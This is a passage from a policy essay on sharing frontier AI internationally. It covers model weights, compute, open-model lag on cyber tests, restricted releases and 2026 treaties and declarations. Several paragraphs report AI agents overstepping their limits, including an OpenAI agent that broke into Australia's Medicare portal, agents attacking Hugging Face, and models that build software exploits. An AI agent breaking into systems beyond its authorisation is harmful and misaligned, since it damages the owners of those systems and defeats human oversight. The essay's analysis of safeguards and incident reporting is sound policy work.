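The seabed case is harder for him to use because its drafters understood who owned the technology and how companies might withhold it. They wrote the duty into company contracts, extended it to outside owners and provided for arbitration over the price. Galindo describes the Authority as the most concrete attempt to build the "New International Economic Order", developing countries' programme for redistributing wealth and power between states. Some of its supporters wanted to go further. The Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui argued in 1979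 that technology itself was common heritage because it expressed knowledge built up over centuries, much as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh now argue about AI. These lawyers had a theory of economic power, but they lost because their opponents had more economic power.

Figueroa is therefore right that formal equality between states can hide unequal power, but wrong to suggest that legal categories cannot take account of it. Treaties can regulate contracts, prices and companies' duties, but they are much less able to make powerful states accept such terms without getting something in return. Figueroa expects international law to be part of the solution and calls for lawyers to work with other disciplines, but that collaboration would not by itself give Kenya more to bargain with. His argument is most useful as a test for proposals. Anyone drafting an AI treaty should ask what a company would do once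 it took effect, and whether the company could keep its advantage by changing a licence or moving to another country.

### What this means for model weights

Secret weights resemble the mining company's know-how and the breeder's unfinished line, the two assets that owners managed to keep out of a compulsory regime. A treaty that ordered developers to hand over their newest weights would probably fail in the same way, even if it paid them. Price alone would be a problem. Stoll explains that a technology licence normally limits the time, place and field of use, so it costs far less than buying the technology outright. A five-year licence for Malawi's clinics to use a model might be cheap. But if Malawi received the weights, the developer could no longer be sure that the limits would hold, and it would want something closer to the sale price. (Stoll points out that the 1982 text barred developing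 states from passing mining technology to third countries but contained no such ban for the Enterprise.) The developer could charge much less if it kept the weights and ran the model for the clinics itself.

A pool of models that start out public, patterned on the crop treaty, would be more workable. Governments could contribute models they had paid for, such as Switzerland's Apertus, and companies could add older ones. Anyone could use and adapt the models. A company that sold a closed product based on one would pay a percentage of sales, while one that published its improved weights would pay nothing. At the crop treaty's rate, a product with sales of \$1 billion would owe \$7.7 million. The developers of the best closed models would rarely owe anything because they have better models of their own. The pool would help countries that need a decent model and cannot train one, but it would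 not give them a share in the most advanced models.

Article 6 of the World Heritage Convention provides a usable formula for weights that stay private. Governments could recognise a common interest in keeping the most capable models secure, require host states to protect them, and expressly leave sovereignty and property rights unchanged. Other governments would gain a right to ask how a host was protecting a model, but not a right to a copy of it. Experience with heritage sites suggests that hosts would also need an incentive to accept this scrutiny. Tourism can provide one for heritage sites. For a data centre, a favourable review might help its customers get insurance or win public contracts abroad.

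Timing also affects what governments can demand. The seabed duty was a condition of a future mining contract, so a company could avoid it by not applying. Governments could attach similar duties to a permit for the next training run. This would lead to fewer expropriation claims than ordering companies to surrender finished weights.

### What this means for training compute

Compute has more in common with satellites. The machines are privately owned and rivalrous, their use is measurable, and a regime could allocate some of that use without changing who owns them. But countries would need leverage to obtain a share. Malawi has less to withhold here than it has under the ITU's rules, because it cannot jam a data centre in Texas as it could a satellite signal. Countries that host data centres, supply chipmaking equipment or control large markets have more leverage to ask for reserved computing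 time, and they could ask for some on behalf of others.

How to divide the hours is a separate problem. Suppose the owner of a cluster with 100,000 chips had to reserve 5% of its capacity, and an international body divided this equally among the 193 members of the United Nations. Each would receive

$$\frac{0.05 \times 100{,}000}{193} \approx 26$$

chips' worth of continuous use. That might be enough for a university group to adapt a small model but is nowhere near enough to train a frontier one. If the 54 African members pooled their shares, they would have about 1,400 chips and could run a serious research project.

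Unused chip time can't be saved for later, whereas an orbital slot can stay reserved and empty for twenty years. Countries should therefore be able to lend or lease their chip hours, as Tonga leased its orbital slots. If an hour on one chip cost \$2 (an invented price), a share of 26 chips would be worth about \$450,000 a year. A country without trained researchers could use that money to train some. The body in charge could also offer unbooked hours to other public projects a few weeks in advance.

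The move to lower orbits shows why the definition of the reserved share matters. If a treaty listed particular data centres or types of chip, its allotments would lose value as companies built new sites and replaced their hardware. A percentage of all large-scale computing, including what companies build after the treaty takes effect, would be harder to negotiate but would stay important as the industry grew.

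## What can be shared without spreading danger?

A country that receives computing time under a treaty could use it to read medical scans or to search another country's software for flaws. Opponents of sharing argue that frontier AI is too dangerous to give away and that a lead in it is too valuable to give up. Advocates reply that poor countries could gain a lot from the parts of frontier AI that are of little use to attackers or rivals. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly others catch up with the leaders even without sharing.

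### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It describes three approaches. Governments and companies could share the chips, data, training methods and skilled people needed to build AI. They could share access to finished systems through an app, through an API (a connection that lets programmers send requests to a model on the developer's machines) or by publishing the weights. Or they could share the proceeds, for example through a global fund.

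Supporters of benefit-sharing have different motives. Development agencies mostly want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want self-determination, so that a country like Kenya could build and adapt its own AI systems. The United States and China may share benefits to win allies and markets, or to persuade other countries to accept their safety rules.

| What the holder shares | Motive it serves best | Main danger | Can the holder take it back? |
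|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Self-determination | Someone trains or runs a harmful model | Yes, if the machines stay with the provider |
| Training methods | Self-determination | More developers reach the frontier and cut corners to compete | No |
| Access through an app or API | Growth, and influence for the provider's country | Misuse that the developer fails to notice | Yes |
| Published weights | Growth and self-determination | Users remove the safeguards | No |
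| Money | Growth | Waste, or capture by a government | Only future payments |

Money is the safest of these to share, since a cash transfer doesn't directly give anyone a new capability. But sharing it is politically difficult, and Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Other shared resources are often of little use on their own. A university with chips still needs engineers, and by one count only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still in India in 2022.

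Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and with applications built for one purpose, such as better farming or health care. One study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of city dwellers were online, compared with 12% of people in rural areas, so a rural clinic in Malawi may need an internet connection before it needs an AI model. Single-purpose applications can be harder to misuse, since a program that only reads chest scans can't be used to break into a server. But some specialised models are dangerous, such as one that designs toxins. In a summary of Dennis and colleagues' study, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that defensive tools, which could include systems for detecting new epidemics, probably carry less risk than other things a state might share.

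### How far open models trail closed ones

If anyone can soon download a model as good as today's best, a duty to share weights adds little, and keeping them secret gives little protection. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on an index that combines many tests. The lag is the time since that date.

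This method is lenient toward open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. It also notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

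The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai and probably the strongest open-weight model at its release in June, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private programming test that CAISI had written itself, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Some of the wider gap may come from the private test being harder, but models probably also score higher on questions that have circulated online.

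The lag in hacking ability matters more for the danger to other countries than the general lag does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures it in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

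| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

The lag between open-weight and closed models is not clearly shrinking. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate for 2023 to 2025 was 3 months, slightly shorter than its current estimate. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

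Some open developers are further behind. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

### What would a duty to share weights add?

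Suppose a treaty required developers to publish their weights $d$ months after release, and open models reached the same level after $L$ months without any treaty. The duty would bring publication forward by

$$\max(0,\; L-d)$$

months. If $L$ is six and the treaty allows a year of secrecy, it brings nothing forward. If it requires immediate publication, other countries get the weights six months sooner, but so do attackers, at the time when the fewest defenders are ready.

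A duty to publish weights after a long delay could still be useful as insurance, because the companies that now publish theirs could stop. A treaty could oblige developers to publish the weights of models older than, say, 18 months, subject to a safety review. The leading developers would lose little while open models remain close behind, and other countries would be guaranteed some access if voluntary releases ended. A developer could reasonably ask for an exemption for any model that is still unusually dangerous, because publication is irreversible. AISI stresses that once the weights are out, developers can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and users can remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

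Since running published weights takes computing hardware, most users in poor countries will rely on a hosted service. In January 2025 a standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost \$20 a month everywhere, or \$240 a year. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was more than a fifth of income per head in low-income countries. A duty to charge poorer users less would help many of them more than a duty to publish weights, and the developer could still block abuse. Dennis and colleagues warn that customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. A contract with a health ministry would make that harder, because the ministry would decide who gets an account.

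### Is shared compute dangerous?

Only a few owners would have to agree to share compute, because five American companies hold over 70% of the world's supply, although some of their machines are in other countries. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the United States and China controlled far more computing power than any other country. Most public computing programmes for researchers are also in rich countries.

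Even the 1,400 or so chips that African countries could pool from a 5% share of one large cluster would not let them build a frontier model. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for each chip, which is roughly the peak speed of an H100, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{1{,}400 \times 10^{15}} \approx 7.1 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or more than two years. Real training runs use chips well below their peak speed, so it would take considerably longer.

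Running an existing model for an attack takes far less computing power than training a new one. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight Chinese models. The DeepSeek model was clearly weaker, but an attacker could afford many attempts with it. Refusing computing time to a university in Malawi would therefore protect hardly anyone, because a criminal with a credit card can rent what he needs.

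Sharing computing time in a data centre is safer than shipping chips, because a cloud provider can distinguish broad types of work, such as training a large model and answering patients' questions, and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Chips might eventually have built-in controls that do something similar, but Dennis and colleagues think this needs much more research. However, cloud access may let a foreign company learn what the recipient's scientists are working on. A jointly managed regional data centre would reduce that problem but cost more.

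### Which safety knowledge can travel?

Safety research that also improves capability is hard to share, for the reasons Blomquist and colleagues give. Reports, tests and results are easier to share, although some details in them are dangerous. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of partial sharing. CAISI published the scores, their uncertainty and a description of each test, but kept four sets of test material private, including 30 malicious requests about hacking and a set of sensitive questions about biology. A ministry in Kenya can learn from the assessment that the model answers more of the biology questions than American models do, without seeing the questions.

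Published results can help attackers a little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and a criminal could learn from this that the model may be worth trying. But he could find that out himself in an afternoon, while a hospital deciding which model to install probably could not. Publishing such a result seems clearly to do more good than harm.

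Publishing a software fix before users have installed it can help attackers exploit the flaw it repairs. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the change can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, summarises a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly \$1,000 each.

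This makes timing central to any duty to share safety knowledge:

| Knowledge | Safe to share widely | Better to restrict at first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What the AI agent did, which safeguard failed and how long detection took | The flaw it used, until the owner has repaired it |
| Test methods | The aim, the scoring and the settings | The questions and answers |
| Evaluation results | Scores and their uncertainty | Working exploits or biological instructions that the test produced |
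| Security fixes | The finished update | The explanation of the flaw, until most users have updated |

OpenAI could have told every government in August 2026 that one of its agents had got into a server through a public query page, but only Australia would have needed to know which server. A treaty could therefore set a short deadline for warning the affected country and a longer one for publishing an account of the incident. Without the second deadline, a company might use "security" as an excuse to keep an embarrassing incident secret permanently.

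### Restricted releases in 2026

Developers of the strongest cyber models have also shared them by giving selected defenders access before the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. In September, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

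The British and American governments have had unusual access to such models. Britain's AISI counts Mythos Preview among the models that showed the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. CAISI, its American counterpart, tested a version of Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off to measure its maximum ability. On a test in which models must build attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. Most governments have no institute with the staff to run such tests, so they would have to rely on British or American results even if a developer offered them the same access.

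The case for a restricted release rests on the lag, which AISI describes as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before others can get similar abilities without the safeguards. That time seems to have been short for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The comparison covers only some tests and comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would gain from rules against open weights. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for cyber abilities in general is a better guide to how long defenders have.

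Countries without access to a strong model still get part of the benefit. When Google repairs a flaw in Chrome, a nurse in Malawi is safer once her browser updates. But no large company will repair the old, locally written software that runs a ministry's payroll. The Medicare portal in Australia was a system of this kind. A government with many such systems has a good argument for access. Still, a developer has reason to hesitate, because the government's intelligence service might use the model to search a neighbour's systems.

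Developers could reduce this risk by sharing the model's findings without sharing the model. Malawi's government would prove that it owns a system and send in the code. The developer would run the search and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Malawi would have to trust a foreign company with its code, which some governments would refuse to do. But this service would be much less useful to an attacker than an open account.

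Open weights can also help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted there, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot change its systems that quickly. Both points are plausible, since Hugging Face has engineers who could deploy a new model during an attack and few hospitals have such staff.

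### Does sharing make countries dependent?

Other critics worry less about attackers than about the power of those who share. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that benefit-sharing is likely to reinforce US and Chinese dominance. They see it becoming a rivalry for influence, like foreign aid, in which other countries choose between two suppliers and gain little ability to develop AI themselves. They also object that the word "benefits" hides how much of the profit comes from other people's resources.

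Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share generously until another country's hospitals and tax offices relied on its models, then threaten to withdraw them. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models, and foreign customers saw how quickly access can end.

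One reply is that refusing a shared model would not make a country independent. Malawi's companies and officials will use foreign AI in any case, and without an agreement the supplier can change the terms at will. A contract with a fixed price and a notice period would leave them dependent but less exposed to sudden changes. This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject sharing altogether, but it does not address Wiaterek and Snoeij's main complaint that the leaders in AI design these schemes and so choose the kinds of sharing that keep them in control. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that a country with a large market, such as India, could demand better terms, including help with building frontier systems at home.

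The criticism is hard to answer completely because the power to withdraw access is also what makes access fairly safe. A developer that can cut off a hacker in Minsk can also cut off a hospital in Lilongwe. Publishing a model's weights removes that power. AISI lists as one advantage of published weights that the supplier can't change or discontinue a model people already rely on, but this also means that nobody can cut off a hacker who is using it.

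A treaty could let suppliers keep the power to withdraw access but limit the reasons for using it. For example, a supplier could suspend an account at once for an attack or a serious security risk, but would need an independent panel's approval to keep it closed for more than a few days. It could not suspend an account over a tariff dispute. Users could also keep an open-weight model installed as a reserve. It would be some months behind the best models, but a clinic that had tested it in advance could keep working if it lost access. These measures would not stop a host state determined to break the agreement, but they would make the breach obvious and reduce the damage.

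### What evidence would settle the question?

Better measurements of how far open models lag would help most. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made. Governments could find out by running the same private cyber tests on every leading open model for a few years. If the lag stayed near six months, a duty to publish older weights would add little danger and would serve mainly as insurance. If it grew to two or three years, the cases for and against the duty would both be stronger, because other countries would be missing more and the leaders would have more to protect.

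The value of a restricted release depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the time it gives them. Companies with early access could report the total number of flaws they found, without describing them, and the share of users who had installed the repairs by the time an open model of similar strength appeared. A share of 90% would justify keeping the strongest models closed for a while, but if the share were 30%, governments should probably spend more on updating old systems, since secrecy would only be postponing the attacks.

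Police and security firms could also record which models criminals use. If attackers mostly ran open-weight models with the safeguards removed, that would count against releasing the weights of stronger models. If they mostly used stolen accounts on closed services, developers' control over access would be less effective than the developers claim.

Finally, somebody has to find out what recipients gain. A trial could give some of Malawi's clinics the newest closed model, others a year-old open one, and others only a reliable internet connection. If patients did equally well with either model, the health ministry would have no reason to ask for the newest one, so the developer would not need to withhold any dangerous capability from it.

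## Would the states that host the laboratories consent?

Even if trials showed that sharing frontier models was safe and useful, the United States and China would not have to share them. Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, and international law has few ways to impose a new duty on a state that refuses it.

### Why the hosts can refuse

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. It binds only those parties, so no government has had to dismantle a warhead because of it. If Kenya, Finland and Brazil ratified a treaty on sharing model weights but the United States and China did not, OpenAI and Alibaba would likewise not have to comply with it at home.

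Creating a rule through custom would be no easier. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice held that a new customary rule needs widespread and almost uniform practice, including that of "States whose interests are specially affected". For frontier AI, those states must include the ones that host the laboratories. Australia could argue that it is also specially affected, since an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal, but the host states' practice would still count. The court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows how much the practice of such states can matter. The UN General Assembly had condemned the use of these weapons for decades, yet the court found no customary ban, partly because the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence.

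The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without each one's consent. It did so in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

Older customary duties, such as preventing serious harm to other countries, need no new consent from the host states, but they require little sharing. Any right to a share in weights, compute or profits depends on what the host states have agreed to.

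### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

Both governments have accepted texts that require little of them. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, without a vote. Under the compact, governments are to promote "digital public goods", which include open AI models. This is the language of global public goods, but it applies to models that are already open and does not oblige anyone to open others. Funding for poorer countries would be voluntary under the compact, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, later set a target of \$3 billion.

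The compact also led to two bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 and limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting open to all UN members, and companies and researchers can also take part. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly's resolution provides for a summary by the two co-chairs instead of a negotiated text.

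Neither body can inspect a laboratory or demand a file, but the United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 states voted in favour. In September the panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to work with the panel. An international body can therefore collect published safety knowledge without the host states' approval, but it depends on volunteers for anything unpublished.

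The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy is the main binding text here. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025. Even once in force, it will bind only the parties that ratify it. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

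American ratification of the convention might change little for OpenAI. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but it lets each party choose how to address risks from other private companies. Its wording comes from human rights law, but it deals with protection from AI and doesn't give anyone a share in the technology.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

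On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement on the most capable models. Press counts of the signatories differ. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders. They come from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

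- from Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
- from Asia and the Middle East: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- from elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France are not on this launch list. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and the statement remained open to others.

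The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The wording on incidents fits common concern, and that on verification fits safeguards. The leaders say only two things about sharing: that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that all regions should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

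The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, defines no threshold and sets up no testing regime. The commitment to "explore" is also weak, because a government can explore an institution for years without breaking its word.

A smaller group went further in Paris on 9 November, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

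ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the other main commitments. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and will build in ways to shut the models down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A clear liability rule could help a country in the position of Australia, which had no obvious route to compensation.

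The Paris Call is soft law, and most of it expresses common concern. The signatories describe the risks as global but leave safety standards to national authorities. The official French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the official Canadian version omits it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking means of enforcement, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

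The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. American companies can therefore accept safety commitments that their government has not joined. The companies can also drop these commitments when they become expensive, and the other signatories would have no treaty to enforce.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

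Three days after the launch of the Call for Control, Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. China published nearly the same text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two versions. The main difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

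Neither government's announcement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, so it would be hard to show a breach. The channel also serves only two countries, so if an American agent broke into another Australian server, the announcements would not entitle Australia to a warning.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

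Bessent was more specific about military AI, describing an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. A spoken agreement can bind states if they intend it to, but a minister's summary in a television interview is poor evidence of that intention. The understanding also includes no inspections to check compliance, as an arms-control agreement might.

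With these steps, each government gains if the other warns it of a runaway agent or keeps people in charge of its missiles, and neither has to give the other a model or a chip. Further agreement on incident reports and test methods is therefore plausible. The two presidents have announced nothing about ownership of the technology or a share for other countries.

| Text | United States | China | Does it bind? | Closest category |
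|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | Accepted in 2024 | Accepted in 2024 | No | Global public good |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Supports both | No | Global public good (safety knowledge) |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Only states that ratify, once in force | Human rights |
| Call for Control | Not on the launch list | Not on the launch list | No | Common concern, with a possible step towards safeguards |
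| US-China dialogue and channel | Joined | Joined | Probably not | Common concern, between two states |
| Paris Call | Not signed | Not signed | No | Common concern |

### What governments say they want

The US government wants American companies to lead in AI and its allies to help protect that lead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position still allows him to negotiate guardrails with Xi alone, since that would give no international body a say over American developers.

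Four days earlier, the United States had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains with the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The declaration treats AI as dual-use technology but has no equivalent of the nuclear treaty's right to peaceful use. Its list of sensitive technologies includes knowledge, which might make some safety research harder to share.

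China objected the next day. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning as saying that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form exclusive groups. She was answering a question about a pact that protects chips and other supplies. Taken literally, a shared asset would mean common heritage, but China has not offered to give up title to its own companies' models. Her statement is better evidence that China wants access to the supply chain than that it would accept joint ownership. China has made its proposals for cooperation through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which also leaves title with developers.

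Middle powers mostly want safety rules without losing American technology. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration. Others took part in the Paris meeting without signing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to give AI a prominent place in his country's G20 presidency in 2027, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

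Developing countries put more weight on access. The African Group objected in February when a UN resolution dropped technology transfer. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control and also joined China's organisation. This seems sensible for countries that want testing expertise from one group and training or cheap models from the other. Joining both also shows that they have not accepted either great power's plan as the only one. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, so they can pass resolutions or ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but they cannot use that majority to obtain a copy of a model.

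### Market access

A group of states without the leading laboratories can still set conditions for selling to its citizens. The European Union already does so through the AI Act. A developer will accept such conditions if they cost less than leaving the market. If a group's customers provide a share $s$ of a developer's revenue $R$, and a fraction $m$ of that revenue remains after the cost of serving them, the developer should accept duties costing up to

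$$msR.$$

With Anthropic's run rate of \$47 billion, and invented values of 20% for $s$ and 50% for $m$, this comes to \$4.7 billion a year. Independent tests and rapid incident reports would cost far less. Handing over the newest weights might cost far more, because the developer would risk its lead in every other market too. Market access is therefore a promising way to get safety duties, but not ownership.

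Governments could begin with laws they already have. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, who thinks a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce European legislation and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. He is probably right that this would be faster. But the EU can act without the United States only where a company sells in Europe or harms someone there, and a treaty might still help countries whose markets are too small to give them leverage over developers.

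The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries outside the treaty in the chemicals it controlled, which gave those countries a reason to join. Smaller countries in an AI treaty could similarly buy frontier services only from developers that accept its tests, wherever those developers are based. Trade law would require these countries to justify the restriction and apply it to their own companies too. The harder problem is retaliation, which led Canada to drop its digital tax in 2025. Retaliating against twenty countries would be harder than against one, provided none accepted a private deal.

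The United States can offer other governments a deal based on access to its advanced AI models. At their June 2026 summit in Evian, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" this access (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). A government that depends on it would hesitate to join a boycott.

### Chip supply

Chip equipment would provide more leverage if the countries that supply it agreed to withhold it. The Netherlands and Germany signed the Call for Control, but Japan and South Korea did not. Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, and A News reports that the Netherlands and Germany were expected to sign it too. According to Tseng, the declaration calls for coordinated efforts against supply chain disruptions. A supplier that cut off American chipmakers to force a vote on model weights would cause such a disruption.

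The United States, in turn, has leverage over other countries. Its November rule on advanced chips exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the new licence requirement for countries such as Singapore, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A local company in Singapore therefore needs a licence, while an American cloud provider operating there does not. Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became a rule, countries with cheap land and power could no longer offer sites in exchange for reserved computing time.

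### Joint procurement and a shared model

Joint buying would provoke less resistance, because it uses ordinary contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already promised in Paris to allow independent evaluation. A group of governments could write that promise into a common contract for their hospitals and civil services, add a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and make payment depend on both. Courts could then enforce what had been a voluntary promise. Small countries could join on the same terms, so a country like Malawi would not have to negotiate alone.

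The host state could still interrupt delivery, as the United States did when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June. The buyers would need a second supplier outside the United States, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, or an open-weight model they had already tested.

They could also build their own model. Canada and Finland agreed in April 2026 to explore working together on frontier models, according to AI Governance Tracker. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* argues that "AI bridge powers" could build competitive models by pooling compute, talent and data. It puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, and existing and planned European capacity at over €20 billion.

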